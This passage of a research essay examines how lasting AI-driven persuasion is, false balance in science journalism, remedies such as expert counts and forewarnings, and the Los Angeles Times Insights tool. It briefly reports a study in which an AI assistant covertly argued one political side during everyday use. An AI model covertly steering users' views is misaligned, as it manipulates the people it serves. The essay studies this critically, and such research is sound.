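Conspiracy theories may be an unusually favourable case for lasting change. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), a randomised trial with parents, compared chatbot conversations with ordinary health information about HPV vaccination. After 15 days, parents in both groups were more willing to vaccinate their child than parents who had seen no message. After 45 days, only the ordinary material still had a detectable effect, and it was small (0.17 standard deviations). Neither approach increased reported vaccinations or made parents more willing to accept flu or COVID-19 vaccines. A detectable effect in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differed, but it suggests that reading can have as lasting an effect as conversation.

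The effect of talking to ChatGPT about climate change lasts for different lengths of time, even across similar conversations. Czarnek and colleagues found that about 36% of the fall in scepticism remained after a month, while Hornsey and colleagues found that the effect had disappeared after two weeks.

Political opinions also tend to drift back. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In their later comparison of AI with human persuaders, 14% remained after five to ten months. Another experiment in that comparison tested appeals for donations to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

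| Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Climate scepticism (Czarnek) | 1 month | About 36% |
| Climate scepticism (Hornsey) | 2 weeks | None |
| British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| British policy questions | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Willingness to vaccinate against HPV | 45 days | None detectable |

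Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that corrective dialogues also immediately reduced belief in theories that have been part of anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries. The result isn't in this table because an immediate effect doesn't show how long the change lasts.

The conspiracy corrections may have lasted so much better because participants thought seriously about the evidence, as Costello and colleagues suggest. Psychologists have long associated careful thought with more durable change. That can't be the whole explanation, since the AI in the political experiments also persuaded people mainly with facts. It may also matter that each participant had named their own reasons and then seen them refuted. A person who learns why the flag on the moon seemed to wave has lost that reason for good, whereas someone with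 a new opinion on taxes will soon hear arguments against it from friends and the news.

One large test found little evidence that repeated exposure makes up for fading. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI assistant subtly argued for one side of a political proposal while people used it for everyday tasks. The researchers estimate that this would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while a single open conversation in a survey would shift it by about 21 points. Openly rereading both sides of a question may affect people differently from subtle hints, but the gap is a reason not to assume that survey results will hold in ordinary use.

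### Who answers the follow-up?

People who liked a conversation, or whose minds it changed, may be more willing to return for a later survey, which can make the effect seem to last longer than it does.

Suppose a conversation lowers belief by 24 points in half the participants and does nothing for the rest, so that the average effect is 12 points. By the follow-up, the effect on the first half has shrunk to 12 points, and the true average is 6. But if 90% of the people who changed their minds return and only 45% of the others do, two thirds of the respondents come from the first group. The average effect among respondents is

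(2/3) × 12 + (1/3) × 0 = 8 points

The researchers would conclude that 67% of the effect had survived, when the correct figure is 50%.

Researchers often check whether the treatment and control groups returned at the same rate. The rates could match even if some people left the treatment group because of how the conversation affected them, since the control group could lose just as many people for other reasons. In the 2024 study, about 32% of the treatment group and 31% of the control group didn't answer the two-month survey. Costello and colleagues also found that people who dropped out of the treatment group had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed, but the conversation may still have affected them differently.

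A harsher test is to assume that everyone who was missing had gone back to their original belief. Costello and colleagues tried this and still found an effect of 12.7 points, but they counted only 14% of participants as missing. Using the 32% who missed the two-month survey gives a rougher estimate of

0.68 × 16.8 ≈ 11.4 points

Even if the correction had completely worn off for everyone who didn't return, about two thirds of the average effect would have lasted. Selective return may have made the correction look more durable than it was, but it can't fully explain the two-month result.

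Dropout made more difference in the Kirk follow-up. About 86% of believers returned after the corrective dialogue, compared with 82% in the other groups. On one question, about whether there had been a cover-up, people who returned were less conspiratorial than those who dropped out in the dialogue group, but more conspiratorial in the comparison groups. Both patterns would make the dialogue look more effective than it was. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who had tended not to return, the effect on general conspiracy beliefs shrank from 3.3 points to 2.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

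### What about paired arguments?

Few experiments check people's opinions again later. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, found that nearly all experiments measured opinions immediately after people saw the AI's arguments. The main debate experiments, by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, did the same.

If the gains from debate fade as changes in political opinion do, they will soon be small. Each extra right answer in the COVID-19 experiment took more than two and a half hours of judges' time. If 40% of the gain were left after a month, each extra right answer that lasted that long would have taken about six and a half hours. This estimate uses a rate of decay from a different kind of experiment, and the true rate could be much faster or slower.

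Fading could also help, because readers who made harmful reversals might drift back to the right answer as they forget the misleading case. The lasting effect depends on whether corrections or harmful reversals fade faster. A follow-up would have to count them separately, because the average could stay stable even if many readers changed their answers in opposite directions.

### Could hearing both sides make a correction last?

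An old argument holds that including an opposing side could make belief change last longer. People who already know the opposing arguments and their flaws may be less likely to change their minds again when they meet those arguments than people who have heard only one side. If so, one-sided correction might do better in a two-month follow-up during which people rarely encounter opposing arguments, but worse in ordinary life, where believers keep meeting people who share the theory.

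In a 1953 experiment by Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis, some students heard a recorded radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. Others heard a version with the same conclusion that also discussed the arguments against it. The two versions changed opinions by similar amounts. A week later, half of each group heard a programme arguing the opposite. That programme almost erased the original effect among students who had first heard only one side, but most of it survived among those who had first heard both.

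In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire developed this idea into inoculation theory. He compared arguments to viruses and proposed that a weak dose of an opposing argument, together with its refutation, should help people resist a stronger dose later. He tested this on beliefs that people had rarely heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People who read attacks on the belief along with refutations resisted a later attack better than people who read arguments in its favour. They were also better able to resist attacks they hadn't seen before.

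The experiments by Lumsdaine, Janis and McGuire support two-sided messages, but each of those messages had one author, who raised the opposing arguments to defend a single conclusion. Paired AI arguments have a separate author for each side, and neither conclusion is presented as final.

In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many experiments and found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they refuted the opposing arguments, but generally less persuasive, at least outside advertising, if they only mentioned them. Paired AI arguments without replies seem closer to messages that only mention the opposing arguments. In a full AI debate, each side refutes the other, so the debate could make readers more resistant to the truth as easily as to the falsehood, depending on whose rebuttals they find convincing.

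There is little evidence on conspiracy theories specifically. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a 2023 review by O'Mahony and colleagues, includes three comparisons in which people first primed to resist persuasion believed conspiracy theories 0.3 to 0.56 standard deviations less than control groups did. But the priming didn't present both sides of a claim, so these results can't show whether paired arguments would make a correction last.

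*Just the Facts* hints at how inoculation might go wrong. Before their conversations with the AI, participants in the second experiment said how often they had heard arguments against their theory and whether those arguments had been weak. How often they had heard counterarguments made no detectable difference to how far the AI moved them. But they moved about 3.5 points less for each standard deviation increase in how weak they had found those arguments. Stubborn people may call every counterargument weak, so this doesn't prove that bad arguments cause resistance. If bad arguments do have this effect, a paired page with a poor case for the true side could fail to correct a reader and also make a better correction less likely to work later.

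## When does showing both sides give a false picture of expert opinion?

Showing both sides misleads readers when most experts agree but equal space makes them look divided. When experts are divided, two opposed cases give a roughly accurate picture. In experiments with news stories and expert comments, people underestimated expert agreement even when told exactly how many experts held each view. Telling readers where experts stand or warning them about the format reduces the harm. Nobody seems to have tested either remedy on AI debates.

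### How balance became a problem

Reporters try to give the two sides of a dispute roughly equal attention, which is sensible when covering an election. It is also convenient for science stories, because a reporter on a deadline may be unable to check which scientist is right but can usually find another who disagrees. But when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one side, giving both sides equal attention creates false balance.

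Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured false balance in American newspaper coverage of global warming. They randomly sampled 636 news articles published from 1988 to 2002 in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans contribute to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans do and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, and this coverage was closest to what climate scientists thought.

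In 1988 and 1989, most coverage stressed the human contribution to global warming. Balanced articles became the most common kind from 1990, as the subject became more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. So newspapers presented the question as more open while climate scientists were becoming more confident of the answer.

Some of the sceptics' backers understood how useful the balance rule was. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, in which oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups proposed to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations, and judge success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Anyone who can supply a second side can influence an outlet that promises both sides equal space. Paired AI arguments remove the need to recruit a scientist, because the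 model will write the second side on request.

Boykoff and Boykoff also classified 78% of articles about how to respond to warming as balanced, and they considered this a bias too. This is less convincing, because whether governments should rely on voluntary or compulsory measures depends partly on values, and a newspaper has good reason to report both positions.

Newspapers have since improved. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% represented the science accurately and 6% were falsely balanced. At the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which were in both studies, the falsely balanced shares were 7% and 4%. The later sample included letters and editorials, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but this difference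 is unlikely to explain the drop from 53% in the earlier study. McAllister and colleagues say people should stop claiming that balanced coverage of climate science is still dominant.

*Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, criticises coverage of the US president's September 2025 announcement about the drug. According to the review, reporters presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid sides, much as an earlier generation of reporters had done with vaccines and autism.

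### Vaccines and autism

In 1998, *The Lancet* published a study by the British physician Andrew Wakefield suggesting that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Columbia Journalism Review's *Sticking with the truth* (2013) describes how balanced coverage helped the claim persist, although the journalist Brian Deer eventually exposed the study as deeply flawed. The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013) cites a count by Christopher Clarke, who classed 60% of British and 49% of American newspaper articles on the subject between 1998 and 2006 as balanced. But Clarke's definition included articles that mentioned neither view, so the share that presented both was presumably smaller.

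Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested how balanced coverage affects readers by randomly assigning 327 people to read one of four news articles. One had claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one had only claims for it, one had only claims against it, and one was about something else. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

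*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) reports a similar experiment by the two researchers with 320 undergraduates. Students who read the balanced article were less sure that vaccines are safe and thought experts were less sure too. They were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

Dixon and Clarke think readers first conclude that the experts are divided, and then become less certain themselves. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation but can't establish it, because they randomly assigned the articles but not readers' beliefs about experts. The article might instead have made readers unsure about vaccines first, leading them to assume that experts were unsure too.

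Earlier experiments gave less consistent results. In a 2004 experiment, adding a disagreeing scientist's comments to an article on climate change did not reliably change how certain the science seemed, but mentioning studies with opposite results did. In a 2012 experiment, people read pairs of articles on a scientific controversy. Opposed pairs made one issue seem more uncertain than agreeing pairs did, but made another seem less uncertain. These pairs are closer to paired AI arguments than a single balanced article is, so two opposed texts may not always make an issue seem more uncertain.

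### What the BBC changed

The BBC's duty to be impartial has sometimes led it into false balance. The BBC Trust, which then oversaw the corporation, commissioned the geneticist Steve Jones to assess its science coverage and published his findings in its *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011). Jones generally thought well of the coverage, but Chemistry World reported his warning that an "over-rigid" application of the impartiality guidelines sometimes gave undue attention to marginal opinions.

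His alternative was "due weight", which means giving a view attention in proportion to its scientific support. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC's coverage* says he was especially critical of reports that presented the existence of climate change as a choice between two equally valid views.

The BBC responded by announcing a new science editor and a forum for sharing scientific information across the organisation. It also began training reporters to recognise false balance. In 2014, the BBC Trust stressed that journalists should try to find out where scientists agree and make that clear to audiences.

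The changes didn't satisfy Jones. *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'* (Ponsford, 2014) reports that he told a debate in London that the BBC was still making the same mistakes. A parliamentary committee agreed with him, according to Carbon Brief's *BBC climate coverage singled out for criticism by cross party parliamentary committee*. The committee's chair, Andrew Miller, said that the *Today* radio programme and other news teams were still giving opinions the same weight as scientific facts. Perhaps the problem persisted because a producer who wants a lively discussion still needs two guests who disagree. Due weight is even harder to apply to paired AI arguments, because the format is designed to give both cases equal prominence.

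### What happens when readers have the exact numbers?

A natural remedy is to keep both sides but tell readers how many experts are on each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this remedy under conditions about as favorable as possible. Earlier researchers had compared articles that differed in several ways, but Koehler gave everyone the same exact figures and showed only some people a comment from each side, so any difference between the groups had to come from the comments.

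His main experiment used a panel of economists from leading American universities. Each participant saw one of these statements, in full, with the panel's answers:

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
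| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

About half the participants saw only the figures. The rest also saw two real comments of a sentence or two, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments. On the carbon tax, one economist wrote that "this is as clear as economics gets", while the dissenter thought a sufficient carbon tax was not feasible worldwide.

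Participants then rated how much the experts agreed. They also estimated the chance that two randomly chosen panel members would share an opinion, and how many of 20 similar economists would agree with the statement. The figures were enough to work out good answers. For the carbon tax, the chance that two panel members share an opinion is

0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 87%

For the minimum wage it is about 35%.

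Among the 393 people whose answers Koehler analysed, those who saw the comments distinguished less sharply between issues on which experts agreed and issues on which they were split (p = .001 for the three measures combined). Nearly all the difference came from two issues on which experts agreed, the carbon tax and taxi fares, where the comments made experts seem more divided than they were.

Koehler also asked people whether experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On the two high-consensus issues, those who had read the comments were less likely to think so. This is probably the most worrying result for a public tool, because a reader can correctly believe a claim and still think it too controversial to act on.

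The dissenting comment about taxi fares included the concession that letting them rise was "probably a good policy", so a careful reader could have taken it as a sign that even the dissenters partly agreed.

The effect was clear when people rated agreement in general, and weaker but still statistically significant when they estimated the chance that two experts would agree. It was not statistically significant when they predicted the answers of 20 more economists. Koehler didn't test whether the effect differed across the three measures. But the pattern makes sense if the comments mainly change people's impression of the experts and affect their arithmetic less, because the prediction question is the easiest to answer from the table.

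Koehler had already found a similar effect with film reviews, where participants had no opinions of their own to defend. They saw how many critics had given an unnamed film positive, mixed and negative reviews, and estimated its overall score on a review website. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. In three versions of the experiment, people who read the opposed excerpts were worse at telling apart films that critics agreed were good and films that critics disagreed about.

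The effect was fairly small in the first two versions (about 0.3 standard deviations). It was about twice as large in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt before giving their estimate. In that version, they gave the good films an average of 84 out of 100 after seeing the opposed excerpts and 89 after seeing only the counts.

After rating ten films in the third version, participants also said how much critics had agreed in general. Those who had read opposed excerpts reported much less agreement than those who had seen only the counts, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. Some of them may have been thinking of the excerpts, which did disagree. Still, a website that shows one debate after another might lead regular visitors to think that experts hardly ever agree, even if each page reports the correct numbers.

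### Why would two comments matter so much?

Koehler suggests several possible causes, though he didn't set out to find the cause. One is that people forget how the evidence they see was selected, or don't allow for it. In a 1980 experiment, people watched an interview with a cruel prison guard. Even when they knew he was unusually cruel, they became more inclined to think prison guards in general were like him.

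Some arithmetic shows how costly this mistake could be. If Koehler had picked two economists at random, the chance of getting one who agreed about the carbon tax and one who disagreed would have been

2 × 0.93 × 0.02 ≈ 4%

For the minimum wage, it would have been

2 × 0.38 × 0.36 ≈ 27%

A random pair of comments would therefore be about seven times as likely to disagree on the divided issue as on the other, and a reader would be right to take disagreement as strong evidence of a split. But Koehler always picked one comment from each side, so the chance of disagreement was 100% on both issues and the pair didn't show how many experts took each side. A reader who forgets this treats the pair as 7-to-1 evidence of a split when it is no evidence at all. Paired AI arguments are an even clearer case, since the page would show two sides even if every expert agreed.

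Another possible cause is that two opposed comments encourage people to sort opinion into two categories, for and against. Psychologists have found that when people divide possibilities into categories, their estimates drift towards giving each category an equal share. Someone might start from an even split and adjust towards 93%, but stop too soon.

The disagreement may also leave readers with a general sense of conflict. People tend to lose confidence when the evidence points both ways, even if the extra evidence makes their judgements more accurate. In one experiment that Koehler cites, people who saw arguments from both sides of a legal case predicted the outcome more accurately than people who saw one side, but felt less sure. Readers of a balanced page may mistake their own doubt for uncertainty among the experts.

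Koehler also considered whether useless information of any kind dilutes the effect of useful numbers. He thought this less likely, because pairs of typical film reviews that didn't conflict seemed to do less harm than opposed ones. But the evidence against it is thin, because in both versions that included typical reviews, the results fell between those of the other two groups and didn't clearly differ from either.

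These explanations suggest different remedies. If readers forget how the page chose its evidence, the page should keep reminding them. If seeing two boxes moves readers towards the middle, it might help to show comments in proportion to each side's support, such as nine from one side for every one from the other. If readers misread their unease, it might help to tell them where it comes from.

### Do weight-of-evidence statements and warnings work?

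In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When fairness is flawed*, tested weight-of-evidence statements, which describe how expert opinion or the evidence is distributed. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of agreement among experts, even when a mainstream scientific view appeared beside it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. But the estimates did not fall among people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, and both their estimates and their belief in climate change could rise.

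In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp says that presenting two sides as equal can leave people doubting the consensus, confused about the truth, or drawn to whichever side is more comforting. This last effect would be stronger for some claims than others, since the case that climate change is nothing to worry about is comforting in a way that the case against a carbon tax probably isn't.

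Imundo and Rapp seem to contradict Koehler, but the two studies may have made different comparisons. Koehler's participants had better information than a general statement and still underestimated agreement. Suppose a reader thinks that 70% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. Reading two opposed cases lowers her estimate to 60%. A statement that the true figure is about 97% then raises it to 90%, although the statement alone would have raised it to 95%. Compared with where she started, the harm has gone and she is better informed, but her estimate is five points lower than if she had read only the statement.

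These numbers are invented, but they show how both findings could be true. Everyone in Koehler's experiment was given the expert count, so he measured how much the comments weakened its effect. Imundo and Rapp measured whether reading a statement prevented the fall that contrarian views otherwise cause. For a website, adding a count to a pair of arguments should therefore help a great deal, but the count alone would probably give readers a more accurate picture of expert opinion.

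The form of the statement may matter too. Koehler notes earlier findings that a vague description, such as calling an expert one of the few who disagree, doesn't completely undo the effect of false balance. In a 2015 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, numbers did more to protect people's beliefs about vaccines when shown with a photograph of one or more scientists representing the majority. A table of percentages may be easy to ignore next to two lively comments.

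Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested other ways to convey the weight of evidence. Across three experiments, 887 people, nearly all German university students, read about an invented disease called dysomeria and a recommended vaccine for it. They then watched a mock television discussion in which a guest questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of the health authorities.

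In some versions, the discussion had three guests on each side. In others, five science advocates faced one denier, which the researchers call outnumbering. Outnumbering had no detectable overall benefit in any of the experiments. This was true in the first two, where only one guest from each side spoke, and in the third, where all the guests spoke and more than 80% of participants remembered how many advocates there had been.

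The second and third experiments also tested the effect of warning people beforehand. Before the discussion, half the participants read a general explanation of false balance, and the other half read about data protection. The explanation didn't say whether the coming discussion was falsely balanced. In both experiments, people who read this warning lost less confidence in the vaccine and less of their intention to get it. The warning also protected their general attitude to the vaccine in the second experiment, but not clearly in the third.

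Forewarning had a modest benefit, explaining at most about 4% of the variation in how people's views changed, after allowing for the other parts of the design. Participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to resist the denier. Schmid and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much of the benefit, and point out that real warnings would also come from some kind of authority. They did not test how long the protection lasts or whether it works for less educated audiences.

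A warning may work where five guests against one didn't because viewers know that a producer chooses the guests, so the line-up need not reflect what scientists in general think. The five advocates also worked for the same agency, which may have made them seem like one source. With an expert count, viewers don't have to infer the balance of opinion from the line-up. The count is therefore not worth leaving out just because outnumbering failed.

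Schmid and colleagues also measured a different outcome. They asked people what they thought of the vaccine rather than what they thought scientists believed about it. A viewer could notice that most experts were on one side and still be frightened by the other side's safety claims. The results show that forewarning protects people's own views from some of the damage, but not whether it corrects a false picture of expert opinion.

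Koehler told his participants that one comment came from each side, but that apparently wasn't enough of a warning. The warning by Schmid and colleagues went further by explaining that such a format can mislead. Perhaps people need to know what mistake they are likely to make, not just how the material was chosen. This is a guess, because no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of notice.

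### Does the problem carry over to AI debate?

AI debate would probably mislead people less than a balanced news story, because the two sides in a debate answer each other, whereas the comments in Koehler's experiment were only shown side by side. Rebuttal was also the most effective protection in the experiments by Schmid and colleagues. In the second and third experiments, whether an advocate answered the denier explained 6% to 15% of the variation in how people's views changed, much more than forewarning did. Forewarning seemed to help about equally with and without a rebuttal, so a debate could use both.

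But in those experiments, only the advocate for the truth rebutted the other side. The denier delivered the same two messages whether or not the advocate replied, and never answered the advocate's points. In an AI debate, the AI arguing for the false claim also replies, and may do it well. A full exchange also makes the disagreement more vivid, and Koehler expected that a video of two experts debating might distort people's impressions more than short written comments do.

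Readers of an AI debate also have to give a verdict, which should encourage them to think about which side is stronger. Rahman and colleagues, for example, found that judges became more accurate about COVID-19 claims. However, the effect in Koehler's film experiments was largest when people had to evaluate each excerpt. Thinking harder about the two cases may help readers decide who is right but draw their attention further from how many experts hold each view. Someone who ends a debate 70% sure of a claim might also assume that about 70% of experts accept it.

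Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that an AI isn't an expert with an opinion. Koehler's dissenting economists did disagree with their colleagues, but an AI-written case shows only that someone can make a case, and a reader who understands this has no reason to infer anything about experts from it. But understanding how evidence was selected didn't fully protect people in the earlier experiments. AI debaters also cite studies and quote scientists, so readers may still see what looks like experts on both sides. And if the same model writes both cases, they will probably be equally fluent, so readers will lose the difference in fluency that sometimes helps them judge human contrarians.

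None of the published AI debate experiments seems to have asked judges what they thought experts believed. The accuracy results can't fill this gap, because a judge can be right about a claim and wrong about what experts think of it. Until someone measures judges' impressions of expert opinion, a developer would be wise to assume that paired arguments without replies will cause false balance on claims where experts mostly agree. Developers can hope, but not assume, that debates with replies will cause less of it.

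People's existing loyalties could make the problem worse. Koehler largely avoided such loyalties in his experiments by leaving out the films' titles and using economic questions that people were unlikely to feel strongly about. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports that falsely balanced coverage of climate change lowered perceived consensus overall, but more among supporters of free markets. If that holds for AI debates, the effect would be largest among some of the readers the proposal is most meant to reach.

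### A screen for a lopsided claim

The carbon tax makes a good example because a real expert count exists. Suppose a website asks whether taxing the carbon in fuels would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. The top of the screen could carry this forewarning:

We show a case for and a case against every claim, even when nearly all experts agree. This can make a settled question look open.

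The count would appear directly below it: "We know of one survey of leading US economists on this question. 93% agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed." A row of 100 small figures, with 93 in one colour, might make the numbers harder to overlook. The closest evidence for this comes from the photographs of scientists in the 2015 vaccine experiment, but it is only loosely related.

Two cases of equal length would follow, each with a short reply from the other side. The reader would then give a verdict and see the count again.

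| Part of the screen | Finding it rests on | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Forewarning | Schmid and colleagues: warned viewers lost less confidence in a vaccine | They tested students, with an invented disease |
| Expert count | Imundo and Rapp: a weight-of-evidence statement removed the fall in perceived consensus | Koehler: opposed comments still had some effect beside exact numbers |
| One case for each side | Schmid and colleagues: extra advocates brought no clear benefit | They tested television guests, not written cases |
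| Replies | Schmid and colleagues: rebuttal reduced the damage | The false side would also get a reply |
| Count repeated at the end | Imundo and Rapp: the statement worked after people had read the contrarian view | Koehler found no clear difference between showing the count before and after the comments |

The count should come first, even though it will influence some verdicts. A designer who wants readers to reach their own verdict might prefer to show it only at the end, and Koehler's result suggests that this would do little harm if everyone read that far. But many visitors will leave halfway down the page, and they are the most likely to remember only two equal columns.

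A reader who trusts economists needs only the 93% figure. The two cases are mainly for people who want to know why economists think so, or who don't trust economists. The figure may do little to persuade this second group, and the forewarning may even look to them like an attempt to tell them what to think. Nobody has tested the whole screen, and its parts may help less together than they did separately.

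The count of experts on each side also has to be accurate. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* shows how much that count can depend on a survey's wording. Its researchers had previously found that only 78% of surveyed scientists in Argentina agreed with a statement about COVID-19 being caused by a virus. When they later emailed 577 Argentine scientists a statement that avoided the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", 142 of the 143 who replied agreed. One possible explanation they give for the earlier figure is that the person who sent the invitation had introduced herself as a philosopher, which might have led scientists to apply a stricter standard of proof.

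Printing the 78% figure on a website would have implied that about a fifth of scientists did not accept something that nearly all of them probably believe. A website should therefore show the exact survey question, who answered it, and when. The carbon tax survey, for instance, is more than ten years old, and the panel might answer differently today.

For many claims, there will be no survey of expert opinion. Doctors' views on whether masks work are weak evidence of whether cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones, so the website shouldn't use a figure from the broader question for the narrower one. It could summarise what systematic reviews have found, or say that nobody has surveyed experts on the claim. It shouldn't print "Experts disagree", because the lack of a survey isn't evidence that they do.

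## What happened when AI counter-arguments reached readers?

The best-documented case is Insights, a feature that the *Los Angeles Times* added to its opinion pieces in March 2025. Within a day, the newspaper had removed the feature's AI-written notes from a column about the Ku Klux Klan. The feature stayed elsewhere on the site, but the newspaper doesn't seem to have published any evidence that it corrected readers' beliefs, or a count of how many readers opened it. More encouragingly, survey experiments suggest that people like balanced AI answers almost as much as answers that take their side, at least when researchers pay them to read both.

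### Insights at the Los Angeles Times

Patrick Soon-Shiong, a doctor who made his fortune in medicine, bought the newspaper in 2018. In autumn 2024 he stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and three of its six editorial writers resigned. According to Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), an Associated Press story, he told Fox News that a one-sided opinion section would be "an echo chamber". In *A letter to readers* (2025), Soon-Shiong announced Insights on 3 March and said more varied viewpoints would help readers "navigate the issues facing this nation".

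Insights covered columns, editorials, reviews and other pieces with a point of view, but not news reports. A reader who pressed a button saw a political label, on a five-step scale from left to right, and a summary of the piece's argument. A list of opposing points followed under the heading "Different views on the topic". The startup Particle helped produce the labels, and Gizmodo's *LA Times Will Label Opinion Articles With AI-Powered ‘Bias Meter’* reports that models from the AI company Perplexity generated the counter-arguments. No journalist checked any of this before readers saw it.

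This only partly matched a paired format. A columnist wrote the first argument at full length, an AI wrote the counter-argument as a few bullet points, and there was no reply from the columnist.

The trouble began with a column in which Gustavo Arellano criticised the city council of Anaheim, near Los Angeles, for failing to mark 100 years since the city threw four Klan-affiliated members off the council. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* quotes two of the notes that Insights added. In one, the AI wrote that local histories occasionally present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". In the other, it wrote that critics thought focusing on the Klan's past influence distracted from Anaheim's modern identity as a diverse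 city.

Ryan Mac, a *New York Times* reporter, posted screenshots and wrote that the AI had "well, actually"-ed the Klan. Some readers cancelled their subscriptions. The newspaper that ran the notes took them down the day after the launch.

Arellano thought that critics had misread the first note. Three days later, he pointed out that the AI had described some local accounts as playing down the Klan's racism, which was the point of his column, and had not played it down itself. Most news stories had left out the note's last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat". Hector Becerra, the newspaper's managing editor, made a similar defence a month later in TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, though he admitted that the sentence was so passive and backwards that people could easily misread it.

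Arellano and Becerra are probably right about the sentence, but much of the misreading came from where it appeared on the page. If a columnist argues that a city has forgotten its Klan past, evidence that local histories play down the Klan supports the column. Insights listed that evidence as a different view, so readers had good reason to take it as a rebuttal. Futurism objected that Insights presented the softer picture of the Klan without a reply.

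Arellano was less forgiving about the other two notes on his column, calling them "wildly out of context", according to Michael Davis, a research fellow who wrote about the affair for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The note about Anaheim's identity was also vague about who held the view. It referred to "critics" and "some residents", who could have been local historians or a handful of people at a council meeting. Readers need to know which they were to decide how seriously to take the objection.

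### A counter-argument for everything

Insights looked for an opposing position whether or not a reasonable one existed. This did little harm on most political columns, because most political views have plenty of opponents. When a contributor criticised possible cuts to the US agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, the AI added the dull but fair point that supporters saw the cuts as part of a broader effort to shrink government. Matt K. Lewis, a conservative columnist who had criticised the Trump administration's deportations as cruel, told the Associated Press that he liked the feature and found its counterpoints "very fair".

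It is harder to argue that other notes helped readers. Euronews (2025) describes a column by LZ Granderson criticising the administration for removing LGBTQ+ symbols and education from government bodies. The AI replied that conservative groups thought policies promoting LGBTQ+ visibility encouraged "toxic normalization". Those groups do hold that view, so the note may have been accurate, but a slogan gives readers no reason to agree or disagree. In response to another column, the AI said Trump's actions lacked the "systemic violence and ideological coherence of Hitler's regime". This is at least an argument that readers could check against history.

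Arellano's column had no obvious opposing view, since hardly anyone would argue that the Klan had been good for Anaheim. The AI tool still had to provide a counter-argument, so it used whatever related material it could find. The same would happen on a site of paired AI arguments that promised a case against every claim. The models would always produce objections, and readers would have little way of knowing which came from a live dispute and which were written only to fill the space.

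The obvious fix is to let the tool print nothing when no opposing view is good enough, but someone then has to decide which views are. Newspaper editors make that decision every day when they choose letters and guest columns, but the *Los Angeles Times* kept its editors out of the process. This may have been what attracted the paper's owner, who distrusted his opinion staff's judgement. Readers who share that distrust might also prefer a tool whose output the staff doesn't edit.

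The journalists' union objected to this arrangement. The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day* reports that Matt Hamilton, the union's vice-chair, supports separating news from opinion more clearly but doubts that analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" will do much to build trust in the media. He warned elsewhere that it could further erode confidence in the news. The union also thought the newspaper should have spent the money on reporters. Mariel Garza, who had resigned as editorials editor over the Harris decision, called the feature a gimmick.

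Some critics questioned Soon-Shiong's motives. The media columnist Margaret Sullivan argued in *The Guardian* that he talked about diverse viewpoints but really wanted to push the newspaper towards Trump. Soon-Shiong denied trying to appease Trump and said the country needed to be less polarised. Even if he was sincere, readers who suspected him had a reason to dismiss the counter-arguments without reading them.

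### The political label

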